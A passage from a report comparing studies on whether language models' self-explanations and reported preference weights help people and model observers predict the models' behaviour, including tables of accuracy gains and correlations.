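Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge differently, by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how edits to a prompt would affect one of the two models. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. The tasks were different, so this doesn't contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but an operator shouldn't assume that a model has special insight into why it did something.

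### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how much a model's own explanations improved predictions in each of the studies that compared predictions with and without them.

| Study | Changed questions | Observers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Written by language models or edited according to linguistic rules | 28 people | 2 points |
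| The same study | The same kinds | Two language models | About 31 points (weaker), 15 points (stronger) |
| Mayne and colleagues | Similar cases, mostly real profiles | Five language models | 4 to 11 points |
| Hong and Roth | Another question about the same passage | GPT-5 mini | 18 to 24 points (reasoning), 3 to 4 points (reason given afterwards) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Edits tried during an investigation | Five language models | None |

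The kind of input probably explains much of the difference. A patient profile has a short list of features, so an explanation that names the two most important covers many of the changes a researcher could make. In an open-ended conversation, the cause could be any phrase, the order of a list or the name of a parameter. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so the obvious explanation was more likely to be wrong. They suggest that the difference in tasks may explain why their findings differ from those of Mayne and colleagues.

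How well explanations do on these tests also depends on how researchers make the changed questions. Chen and colleagues had language models write questions to fit each explanation and discarded those it didn't cover, which favours the explanation. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, even the edits that made little difference had seemed promising to the investigating agent, so an explanation that gives a plausible but incorrect cause does especially badly on such a test. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became less helpful as the changed case differed in more features from the original, so an explanation that helps predict the response to a nearly identical request may not help with a very different one.

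Observers who predict well without explanations generally gain less from them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two best observers were right 78% and 79% of the time without explanations, and explanations added about five percentage points. The other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. The difference is smaller but remains when the gain is measured as the share of errors eliminated, which was about 23% for the two best observers and a third for the others.

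The baseline can also make a gain look larger than it is. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the language models, unlike the people in the study, could decline to make a prediction, and the researchers counted this as wrong. In one comparison, the weaker model made a prediction on 57% of questions without explanations and on 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 69% and 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

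In Mayne and colleagues' study, observers without explanations were too ready to predict that a model's answer would change. They predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The explanations may therefore have helped partly by making observers more cautious about predicting a change, without teaching them the model's priorities. Comparing the results with an observer who always predicted no change would help show how much of the gain came from this caution.

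### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers use language models as observers because they are cheap and can make thousands of predictions. Their predictions can show whether an explanation contains useful information, and which of several explanations contains the most. If an explanation doesn't improve a strong model's predictions, an operator probably shouldn't rely on it, though it might still help a person who lacks background knowledge the model already had.

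Explanations may not help people predict a model as much as they help a model observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared the two directly and found that the model observer's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would match half the time.

Chen and colleagues reported much better agreement. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 compared with 0.50 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But these people had passed a qualifying exam and followed strict instructions to judge what an explanation logically implied, so the results suggest that a model can replace a trained reader applying fixed rules. The volunteers in the other study predicted in whatever way seemed sensible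 to them, which is closer to what an operator does.

A model observer also can't show whether an operator will have time to read an explanation, remember it a week later or become overconfident because of it. The model can read hundreds of words of reasoning without getting tired, and it may not make the mistakes that people make about agents, such as assuming that an agent shares their goals. Researchers can use models to narrow down a large set of explanations, but they still need to test the best ones on people like those who will supervise the agent.

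### Asking about a specific change

An operator could ask the model whether a particular change would have altered its answer, instead of asking for a general explanation. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with the personal disputes, asking whether the verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. For each model, the opinion had made a large difference in half of the 300 cases and little or none in the other half. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, so both were right half the time.

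Training the models to predict the effects of edits helped, even though the training data did not include these disputes. Qwen3-8B then answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered. An operator therefore can't rely on such answers without first checking some of them by making the change and running the model again.

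### Asking for the weights

In the closest test of whether a model can state its priorities, the model has to give them as numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, called Macbeth, always chose between condos that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers picked the weight on each feature at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

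The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used them to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, so that the model couldn't look back at its choices, they asked it how heavily it weighed each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, barely correlated with the trained models' estimated weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just guessing what most people would want.

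Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. They also asked the models about choices by 100 new agents, for which they had to rely on their existing assumptions.

| Model and preferences | Correlation before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, newly learned | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, newly learned | 0.50 | 0.75 |
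| GPT-4o, existing | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, existing | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Even before the extra training, the models' correlations were higher than the 0.32 that Huang, Qin and colleagues found between other models' questionnaire answers and choices. The studies aren't directly comparable, but a model may describe its priorities more accurately when asked about a specific decision than when asked about values in general.

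However, these weights described what the models thought a character would choose, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. They may be weak evidence of how well a model can report the priorities it follows when it acts for a user. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't establish whether the models were examining their own decision-making, because learning the preferences could have taught them to give matching descriptions as a side effect.

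A correlation of 0.54 would be only moderately useful to an operator. Suppose the operator multiplies each feature by its reported weight and predicts that the model will pick the option with the higher total. If the options vary at random in all five features, and *r* is the correlation between reported and actual weights, the share of correct predictions is roughly

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This gives an accuracy of about 68% when *r* is 0.54 and 77% when it is 0.74, compared with 50% for guessing. Most errors would come in close choices, where a small mistake in a weight can reverse the prediction.
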